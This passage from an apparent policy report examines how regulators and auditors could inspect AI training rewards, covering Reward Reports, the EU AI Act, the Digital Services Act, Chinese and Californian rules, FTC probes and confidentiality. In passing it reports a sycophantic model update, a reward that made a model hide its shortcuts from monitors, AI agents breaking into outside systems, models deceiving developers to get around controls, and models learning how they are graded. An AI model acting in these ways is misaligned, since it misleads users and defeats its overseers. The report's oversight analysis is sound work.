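| Implementation | How the designers built the reward and where its data come from | A reward based on minimizing safety risk; no date for retraining |
| Evaluation | Test results and how far to trust them | Crowdworkers' ratings, mostly from short conversations |
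| System maintenance | When to revise the report, what should trigger an early revision, and a log of changes | No schedule or agreed triggers; no changes to the chatbot as of January 2023 |

The template covers much of what someone auditing a system's objectives needs. If the reward combines several terms, the designers should explain how they chose the weights. They should also list any metric they use to tune the system but don't include in the reward. For example, a company that picks versions by user retention would have to disclose this to fill in the field honestly, even if retention isn't in its reward formula.

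A Reward Report is supposed to change throughout a system's life, whereas a model card describes one version of a model. Gilbert and colleagues give two main reasons for this. Developers retrain systems on data from their use, so the behavior rewarded now influences later training data. The world also adapts to the system. When X gave posts points for replies, some users began writing posts designed to attract replies. The weight on a reply could stay the same while the kind of post it rewarded changed, and a description written at launch would no longer be accurate.

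Another of their examples shows how this should work. They imagine that California's transport department uses a program to advise self-driving cars near a freeway exit in order to prevent stop-and-go traffic. The deployment is fictional, but the reward is specific:

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the speed of traffic in meters per second, 25 is the target speed, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. The reward falls by 0.1 if one car closes its gap from one second to zero, and by the same amount if traffic slows to 0.1 meters per second below the target. The formula therefore penalizes tailgating only lightly. It discourages crashes mainly because a crash ends the simulation, so the program loses the reward it would have earned afterward. A traffic engineer could question this balance without running the program.

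In the fictional log of changes, the program does worse on the road than in simulation. The engineers discover that they simulated too short a stretch of freeway, so they extend it from 500 meters to 800. They also notice that the program holds up diesel vehicles, but they list this as a known failure only after residents complain. A reader can follow what the engineers knew and when. Because the log is fictional, it provides no evidence that real companies would keep such a candid one.

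The BlenderBot 3 report is less tidy but more informative about practice. Its fields on measurement and engineering tricks appear to be blank. The report relies on public material and correspondence with Meta's team, so some gaps may only mean that Meta hadn't published an answer. It also warns that users reacted positively to only about 4% of the larger model's messages and reported problems even less often. Votes that rare may reflect only the best and worst responses, so the chatbot could be less helpful or more offensive than the votes suggest.

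The report also asks how Meta would weigh users' votes against the paid labels from the original training. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also included a new reward based on users' votes. If OpenAI had been required to answer the same question in writing, someone there would at least have had to consider how to weigh that reward against the primary signal.

Developers would need to write Reward Reports, as many do with model cards. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository for contributions. The paper's other examples include the game-playing program MuZero and the film recommender MovieLens, but none is a company's report on its own commercial product.

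### Comparing a specification with the rewards

Large developers have put more public effort into model specifications, which describe how a model should behave rather than how the company scored it. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a GovAI policy brief, compares several. OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle "Don't be sycophantic" and gives detailed descriptions, examples and exceptions for its principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes "Claude only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". An earlier version was much vaguer in places. One principle was to choose the response that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", with no further explanation.

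Principles can also conflict, as when an honest answer would help someone build a weapon. The Model Spec has more than 30 principles, which make more than 435 pairs that could conflict. OpenAI handles conflicts with a chain of command that ranks principles and instructions.

A specification may or may not be part of the training objective. Some developers use written principles to train the model, for example by having an AI judge apply them, but others might publish a principle that no grader checks. To find out, an auditor can ask which reward signals support each principle and which could work against it.

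For the principle about sincere assertions, the auditor would look for graders that check truthfulness, and then for signals that reward confidence regardless of accuracy. A conflict between the two is quite likely, since all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedged answers. The auditor could then write pairs of responses in which only one follows the principle, and count how often the full reward formula favors it.

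Auditors can also start from the rewards and look for a matching principle. According to Chan, the earlier constitution had no principles about how independently the model should act. If a company with a specification like that rewards its model for finishing long tasks without asking for help, it is training a behavior that its public document doesn't mention.

### What European law requires

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model's objective. They must keep technical documentation and give it, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale, and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (Council of the EU, 2024).

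This wording comes closer to covering the reward than anything in the model card template, but it doesn't specify how much detail to give. The same clause covers "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", and "parameters" could mean the network's billions of learned numbers or settings such as reward weights. The three invented answers below all arguably fit the wording. The second and third use details from NVIDIA's account of Nemotron 3 Nano.

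| Possible answer | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| "We optimized the model to be helpful and safe." | Almost nothing, since nearly any developer could write this |
| "We used scores from a reward model for helpfulness, and programs that test code." | Whether these graders exist and whether the list is complete |
| "We also rewarded short reasoning and short answers, each with a weight of 0.5." | Which of two responses wins, and whether the training logs match the stated weight |

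The EU's code of practice gives companies a standard way to meet these duties. Its introduction, in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, describes three measures, including a documentation measure that covers Annex XI. Companies can use a Model Documentation Form for that measure. *Model Documentation Form*, a copy from the software vendor Dastra, describes the form as including everything the measure requires. The form starts with the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, and evidence of the model's authenticity. Identifying the model matters to an auditor because a truthful account of one version's rewards may be wrong for the next. But evidence that a file is the right model doesn't prove that the company trained it with the rewards it described.

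A separate part of the code covers intended behavior. It applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that sign the code commit to giving the AI Office a specification that sets out the model's principles, how it should prioritize principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt.

Chan argues that this requirement exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures suit the risks. On that reading, a company must include every detail that could significantly affect those risks, but it can leave out much else. A rule against helping with chemical weapons, for example, should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. The specification should also include the system prompts for all the company's own products that use the model. These prompts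 can differ, as when the one for xAI's Grok 4 chatbot had an instruction about political neutrality that was missing from the version for software developers.

This is Chan's interpretation, not official guidance. Under it, the specification would still not cover some problems with rewards. For example, a model that gives slightly overconfident advice about medication could harm many people without raising any of the large-scale risks that the code is mainly about.

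Even so, the two duties could work well together, because a company's specification describes what it wants and its Annex XI documentation should describe what it optimized. An official with both could look for principles that no reward supports. If the documents were too vague to compare, the official would need the AI Office's powers to demand more information.

### What companies make public

The AI Act requires little of this information to be public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose anyway, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. To meet the "model objectives" indicator, a company must clearly describe what each training stage optimizes or how it changes the model.

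About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Anthropic earned three of the 34 points available for information about how it built its model, all for how it acquires data, so it earned none for objectives. IBM earned all 34, which suggests that most companies could disclose much more than they do.

The average score across all indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the drop may come from the new scoring, since 55 indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically optimized for in post-training. Seven companies did so. Others tended to list what their models were good at without making clear whether they had trained for it, so their lists described behavior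 but not necessarily objectives.

A company could get a perfect score on the index without letting outsiders inspect its reward. None of the 100 indicators is specifically about reward weights, graders or preference labels, and a company could probably earn the point for objectives with a general description. The index also leaves out NVIDIA, which declined to take part. NVIDIA's account of Nemotron 3 Nano gives the weights on its brevity signals, which is more useful to someone auditing the model's objectives than a high score on the index would be.

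Other developers have sometimes published details about a single reward. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a penalty that accidentally reached a model's reasoning, and OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Both companies deserve credit, but they were explaining particular problems, so readers can't tell from these accounts what other rewards the companies use.

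### Whether self-written documents are worth having

A company can write whatever it likes in these documents, as the formats' inventors largely concede. Mitchell and colleagues write that a model card is only as accurate as its creators are honest, and they doubt that standards will soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains.

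Companies also have a reason to be vague about rewards, because a precise statement can turn out to be false, while "we optimized the model to be helpful" is almost impossible to disprove. Wan and colleagues note that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits, and the same may be true of reporting a reward that caused harm. If a regulator punishes false statements but accepts uninformative ones, companies will probably avoid saying anything specific.

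The best reply is that other people can check a specific statement, sometimes without special access. Chan suggests comparing a specification with the company's advertisements, safety tests and descriptions of its training data. For example, if a company advertises a model that works alone for hours, its specification should cover autonomy. Officials can also compare the system prompts a company submits with ones that outsiders have extracted from its products.

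With access to training logs, an auditor can check the numbers too. Suppose a company reports a weight of 0.5 on each of its two brevity signals. The auditor finds a response with a base reward of 4.0 that scored −0.5 on both signals. If the weight is w, the total should be:

4.0 − 0.5w − 0.5w = 4.0 − w

A logged total of 3.5 matches the stated weight, while 3.7 would mean the weight was really 0.3. Proving that the logs came from the right training run is harder, but without the written weight the auditor would have no claim to compare them with.

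Asking companies for written answers can also bring out new information. For the 2024 edition of the index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But this depends on their cooperation. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and only seven did in 2025, although the researchers contacted more companies in 2025. Even a well-designed voluntary template is likely to attract the companies with the least to hide, which is a good argument for making some of its questions compulsory.

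The answers to those questions should be specific enough to check, such as the list of reward signals, their weights, the text each one receives and the metrics used to decide on release. Even an honest company can get these wrong. Google's engineers did not mean to penalize their model's reasoning, so a description of that run written beforehand would probably have been sincere but false. An auditor could have found the error by testing a description this specific.

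## Regulators' legal powers to inspect objectives

A company can refuse to let outsiders check its account of an objective. It can also leave out something the law requires it to disclose. Volkswagen did this for years, hiding from US regulators the software that let its diesel cars pass emissions tests by recognizing when they were being tested.

### Why a duty to disclose didn't stop Volkswagen

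The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests cars on rollers in a laboratory. When Volkswagen's software detected such a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In its formal accusation of September 2015, EPA listed the clues the software used, including the car's speed, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which can stay still while a car on rollers reaches highway speed.

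A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate to sell a car in the United States. Its application must list every "auxiliary emission control device". The term covers any part of the design, including software, that senses a condition such as speed or temperature and uses it to change how the emissions controls work. The manufacturer must describe what each device senses and controls, and justify any that makes the emissions controls less effective. A device that weakens them in ordinary driving is a "defeat device" unless there is an accepted reason for it, such as protecting the engine from damage. EPA can't certify a car that has a defeat device.

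This duty covers the mechanism and the reasons for it as well as the test results, which is more than most AI rules require. But EPA depended on Volkswagen to write the list. Volkswagen would have lost its certificates if it had listed the software honestly, and the laboratory test couldn't expose the omission because the software was designed to pass that test.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and measuring their exhaust on the road. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met the limit. The two Volkswagens had different exhaust-cleaning systems, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air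 Act violations*, so a single faulty part was an unlikely explanation.

The road tests couldn't reveal the cause. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, had demanded an explanation (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The agencies had by then made clear that they wouldn't certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. EPA soon told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015).

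The disclosure duty was still useful afterward, because the EPA could accuse Volkswagen of leaving the software off its applications without first proving that the exhaust had harmed anyone. A duty to list reward signals would help an AI regulator in the same way, but the regulator would need an independent way to detect a false list.

### General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation that the Act prescribes and any other information needed to check compliance. It can do this without waiting for an incident. The documentation includes the Annex XI account of what the model is designed to optimize for. "Any other information" is broad enough to include reward weights and instructions to graders, if officials can explain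 why they need them.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a copy of the Act's text, it can do so if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

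It is less clear whether Article 92 covers the training objective, because the Article gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A company could argue that this excludes a reward model, which is a different model, and a grader's code, which isn't part of the program that runs a chatbot. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules for these evaluations. The rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Their preamble, on EUR-Lex, repeats the phrase about source code.

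Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes an earlier draft of those rules. The draft's forms of access included internal access, the model's parameters and its hosting infrastructure. Most of this is white-box access, which would reveal little about the rewards. The draft also required each decision to specify which components the provider must give access to, so an official would have to know that a separate reward model existed before asking for it.

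*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers as well as false ones, so a company could be fined for answering a precise question with a vague sentence about being helpful and safe.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a reporter that the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.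 Euractiv's article on the interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, mentions no questions about rewards or preference data.

The Commission's later questions followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In September a spokesman said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

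The question about monitoring could lead regulators to an objective. Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, which made the model mention fewer of its shortcuts, so an official who wants to know why a model has become harder to monitor should ask whether any reward signal took its reasoning as input. A useful Article 91 request would name the model version and ask for the full record of its reward signals. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

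### High-risk systems under the same Act

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who qualifies for public benefits. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, and Article 74 gives them full access to a system's documentation and to the data its provider used to train, validate and test it. The documentation must state what the system is designed to optimize for.

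Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

That order makes sense for many objectives. With the documentation and data for the US hospital software, for example, an official could have found that its target was total costs and that it harmed Black patients, without reading any code. But if a system is trained with reinforcement learning, its reward function may exist only as code, which the official could not read until the last step.

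Officials can't use much of this yet. The EU postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the categories listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and benefits. Until then, providers don't have to meet these requirements, so authorities have little basis for demanding code to check compliance.

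### Social media feeds under the Digital Services Act

The EU has already used another law, the Digital Services Act, to investigate what systems optimize. Under Article 40, the Commission or the platform's national regulator can require a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms, including its recommender systems. Testing matters because the metrics a platform uses to decide what to launch may appear only in its A/B test records. During an inspection, the Commission can also demand explanations from staff and access to the algorithms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

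In January 2025, the Commission gave X about four weeks to hand over internal documents on its recommender system and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year, and asked for access to technical interfaces that would let officials study how accounts go viral. These measures allowed officials to examine both the recommender's objective and its behavior. The order to keep documents is especially useful for auditing objectives because it prohibits the company from deleting records that auditors may need.

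A year later, the Commission extended the investigation to X's planned switch to a recommender based on Grok. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't examine Grok's prompts or parameters because X had left them out of its public code, but the Commission can legally demand them. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other violations, which concerned the design of its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data.

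The case against TikTok is more directly about what a platform values. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalized recommender. It also took the view that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night. Preliminary findings don't establish a violation, and the company can reply to them.

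### China's algorithm filings

China requires companies to describe an algorithm's purpose even when they are not under investigation. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilize people has had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The filing covers the algorithm's type and where the company uses it, and includes a self-assessment and a text for publication. Public entries describe the algorithm's basic principles, operating mechanism, uses and purpose.

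The public part can be general. BBC News reported in August 2022 that, according to its entry, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, judges users' interests by what they click, comment on, like or dislike. This lists some inputs but not their weights, so a reader couldn't tell whether an angry comment counts for more than a like. Companies give the regulator more than they publish, but outsiders can't easily tell how carefully officials read it.

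The rules also restrict the objective itself by barring companies from setting up algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In November 2024, the regulator and several other agencies began a campaign that required platforms to check their own algorithms for problems, including feeds that limit users to a narrow range of content and delivery software that puts too much time pressure on couriers.

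Separate measures for chatbots and other generative AI, in force since August 2023, are unusually explicit about training. They require a provider under inspection to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labeling rules and how its algorithms work. Labeling rules would include the instructions that tell annotators which of two responses to prefer, so an inspector could learn what a label such as "harmless" meant.

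But the same measures require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". An official with the labeling rules can check whether annotators reward political conformity as easily as whether they reward flattery. Other countries could adopt the inspection power without that aim, but they would still need to decide which features of an objective an inspector may object to, because officials who can inspect a reward can easily begin to dictate it.

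### What California and other states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

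None of these provisions requires a company to disclose its reward signals, weights or preference data. A developer could comply fully by describing its tests for dangerous capabilities. The law also addresses disasters, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, would have fallen far below that threshold.

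SB 53 could still lead investigators to an objective indirectly. Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test and increases catastrophic risk. An official who receives such a report would have good reason to ask what the model's training rewarded. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

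*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies a way to check their claims. It says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours but, like SB 53, focuses on safety plans and incidents. Companies decide what to put in their safety plans, so an audit of whether a company follows its plan wouldn't necessarily include the objective.

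Another California law, AB 2013, comes slightly closer to requiring disclosure of objectives. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, which must describe the types of labels in any labeled dataset. A developer could probably meet that requirement by writing "human preference ratings". State consumer protection lawsuits have revealed more. Kentucky obtained the TikTok documents about the 60-minute prompt for teenagers through its lawsuit, without needing an AI law.

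### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can compel companies to produce documents, answer written questions and testify. In September 2025, it used a separate power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they measure harm to children. These questions cover the business metrics behind a chatbot, even if the FTC never asks for a reward formula.

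In 2026 the FTC began investigating AI developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed it subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

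These reported topics don't include training objectives, but an investigation of deception could easily lead to them. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as giving candid advice while its training gives heavy weight to users' approval. The reward formula and internal emails about the choice of weight would be evidence that the advertisement was misleading. Executives can also explain under oath why the company kept a reward signal, which documents may not show.

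The FTC needs a possible violation of consumer protection law to investigate, and it usually keeps the material it collects confidential unless it brings a case. If an investigation uncovers a bad reward function, other developers and the public may therefore be unable to learn from it.

### Six companies' promise to hire auditors

The federal government has also relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach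 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In December the companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed on deadlines of December 31, 2026, for each to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, and January 31, 2027, for each to have minimum standards for internal controls in place. Each will also aim to have its board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

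The published commitments don't specify what the auditors may see. One company could give its auditor reward code and training logs, another could give a set of policies and a few interviews, and both would have met the deadline for hiring an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal standards, but the gaps are real, and a firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently be hired to judge them.

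The auditor's task is also narrower than an audit of objectives. The auditor assesses whether the controls work, and controls can work as designed while training rewards the wrong thing. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had run its required tests on the GPT-4o update would have found nothing wrong, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. An auditor who wants to go further can cite the accord's reference to monitoring alignment during training and ask for the reward signals, but the company can refuse without breaking any law.

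### Comparing the powers

| Regime | Who may look | What they can see | What allows them to look | Known use on an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car emissions rules | EPA | A list of devices that alter emissions controls, with reasons | Every application to sell a car | Volkswagen, after road tests by outsiders |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents and other necessary information; the model and source code | A need to check compliance; for evaluations, insufficient information or a large-scale risk | No reported request for rewards; questions about monitoring come closest |
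| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documents and training data; source code as a last resort | Checks on compliance, with the main requirements applying from December 2027 | Too early |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission and national regulators | Explanations of recommender systems and their testing; algorithms | Supervision of very large platforms | X's recommender documents; TikTok's design |
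| China's filing and generative AI rules | The internet regulator and other agencies | Purpose and mechanism; labeling rules during inspections | Launch of a covered service; inspections | Routine filings and a campaign on recommendation algorithms |
| California's SB 53 | The public, the emergency office and the attorney general | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Annual updates, model releases and incidents | None required |
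| FTC investigations | The FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | A possible unfair or deceptive practice | Questions about engagement in 2025; no reported demand for rewards in 2026 |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Not defined | The company's own promise | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

The strongest powers over objectives so far apply to social media feeds, where regulators have spent years on complaints about addiction and divisive content. For chat models, the EU can legally ask about rewards but has concentrated on security and incidents, which is a reasonable priority after AI agents have broken into other companies' computers. As a result, nobody has tested how much of a training objective a company must hand over, or how it would defend a refusal on grounds of trade secrecy.

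### Understanding what the company hands over

Volkswagen's files would have been hard to interpret even for an official who had them. Contag and colleagues (*How They Did It*, 2017) extracted the software from the cars' engine computers and worked out how it detected a test. The documentation called the relevant logic an "acoustic" function, as if it concerned engine noise, so an official who searched the files for "emissions test" could easily have missed it. The researchers had to trace which conditions switched the function on and how it affected the exhaust.

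Reward records can also mislead without anyone intending it. A lawyer who sees a large weight on accuracy and a small one on user approval might conclude that accuracy dominates. Someone who has trained models would know that each signal's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Checking that variation requires a different set of records, which the official has to request while the company still has them.

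Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. For social media, the Commission can call on its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which employs data scientists. But in an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, three nonprofits argue that the most demanding duties on AI companies still rest on what the companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and could reasonably add claims about rewards.

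Regulators will need to hire from more than one profession. Technical evaluators know how models behave, while professional auditors know how to test whether evidence is complete and whether a control works. Desai argues that neither background alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. In an audit of objectives, one person has to recognize that a grader rewards a summary's format and ignores its content, and another has to establish that the grader in the file is the one the company used.

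Regulators would benefit from involving technical experts before they send a company the first request. If the experts join only after the company has answered, they may find that officials asked for "the training method" and received an accurate description that omits the weights. Experts who write the questions can ask for the reward code, a sample of scored responses and the log of changes together, and then check each against the others.

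## Confidentiality objections and ways to inspect in private

A company may object to such a request by saying that its reward code is confidential. The usual reasons for confidentiality are much stronger against publication than against inspection by an auditor with a legal duty to keep the material private. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

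### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company may run months of failed experiments before it finds graders and weights that work, and a rival who could read them would skip those experiments. NVIDIA published many such details for Nemotron 3 Nano, but it earns most of its money by selling chips, so it benefits when other people train models. A company that sells access to its own model has more to lose by publishing these details.

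Some parts of an objective are more useful to a rival than others. A rival would learn little from a 0.5 weight on short answers without the reward model it is balanced against, but could use a new data-filtering method right away. In 2025, Anthropic removed details of its data filtering and training from a public report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the full version, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the details would plausibly have helped competitors and that publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety.

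The best reply to the confidentiality objection is that an auditor bound to confidentiality can inspect trade secrets without revealing them to competitors. US law already distinguishes between confidential disclosure and publication for other products. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because it took the manufacturers' trade secrets without compensation. The ruling left in place a federal requirement that manufacturers give health officials an ingredient list in confidence.

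According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems reasonable for individuals. Another would have company employees watch the evaluators work. That could hinder an audit of objectives, since an engineer may be less willing to describe a bad reward with a colleague listening.

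### The fight over trading firms' source code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission tried to get routine access to the code behind automated trading. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading in December 2015 and revised the proposal in November 2016, according to its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

The original proposal would have required trading firms to keep a repository of all the source code they used, with a record of who made each important change, when and why. Firms would have had to open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department on request, as they do with ordinary business records. An auditor of AI objectives would want much the same record of changes for reward code.

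The CFTC counted 54 comment letters from exchanges, trade associations, public interest groups and others. Some opposed the registration of trading firms or the detailed rules on risk controls. Others objected that the proposal would have let officials get source code by asking for it, without a subpoena. A firm that receives a subpoena can refuse to comply and make the agency persuade a judge to enforce it. Firms also doubted that the CFTC could protect their code from hackers.

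The 2016 revision dropped access on request. The CFTC would have needed either a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand that the commissioners had to approve. This made casual requests less likely, but a special call still bypassed the courts, and the industry continued to oppose the proposal.

In June 2020, the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the whole proposal. The CFTC also decided not to pursue rules compelling firms to hand over source code "absent a subpoena". It proposed broad principles for exchanges instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020).

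The CFTC kept its subpoena power after the withdrawal but lost routine access. It also lost the requirement that firms preserve code and record changes, which might have been more valuable, because a subpoena can't recover a record that a firm never kept. Lawmakers who want to inspect AI objectives could handle preservation and access separately, by requiring every large developer to keep its reward code and logs but letting officials read them only for a stated reason that the company can challenge in court.

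The comparison isn't exact. A rival with a trading firm's code could bet against the firm the same day, a more immediate danger than a rival copying a reward formula. The CFTC also needs the code less than an AI regulator needs the reward function, because exchanges already record every order and trade.

### Outsiders who learn the metric

Publication also makes a metric easier to game, as with X's points for replies. Chatbot users have less reason to chase a reward they don't receive, but companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products would like to know what its graders favor. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses that quote named officials, a marketer could fill web pages with such quotations for the chatbot to find.

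A greater concern may be that models learn how they are graded. Developers train on text from the web, so a published description of a company's graders could end up in the training data of its next model. Højmark and colleagues changed how copies of o3 behaved by training them on invented documents about what the grader rewarded. Accurate documents might have a similar effect on a reward-seeking model.

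Private inspection avoids most confidentiality problems if the auditor publishes only general findings. The auditor can warn users that the reward favors confident answers over hedged ones without listing the exact phrases that score highest. Such a list would mostly help people trying to exploit the reward.

A company can also publish details later. In 2025, Anthropic told METR in confidence how much pressure training had put on its models' written reasoning, and later published information on the subject with its Haiku 4.5 model.

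### Privacy of users and annotators

Preference data can include real conversations about illness, work or family, along with the choices of identifiable annotators. Removing names does not reliably protect the people involved. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

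An auditor rarely needs to know the identities of people in the data. They can read a random sample on the company's premises after software has removed names and addresses, then run an approved program on the full dataset and take away only totals. Totals can still leak information, because anyone who sees one total that includes an annotator's choices and another that excludes them can subtract to find out what that annotator chose.

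*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each total:

published count = true count + noise, with noise of average size k/ε

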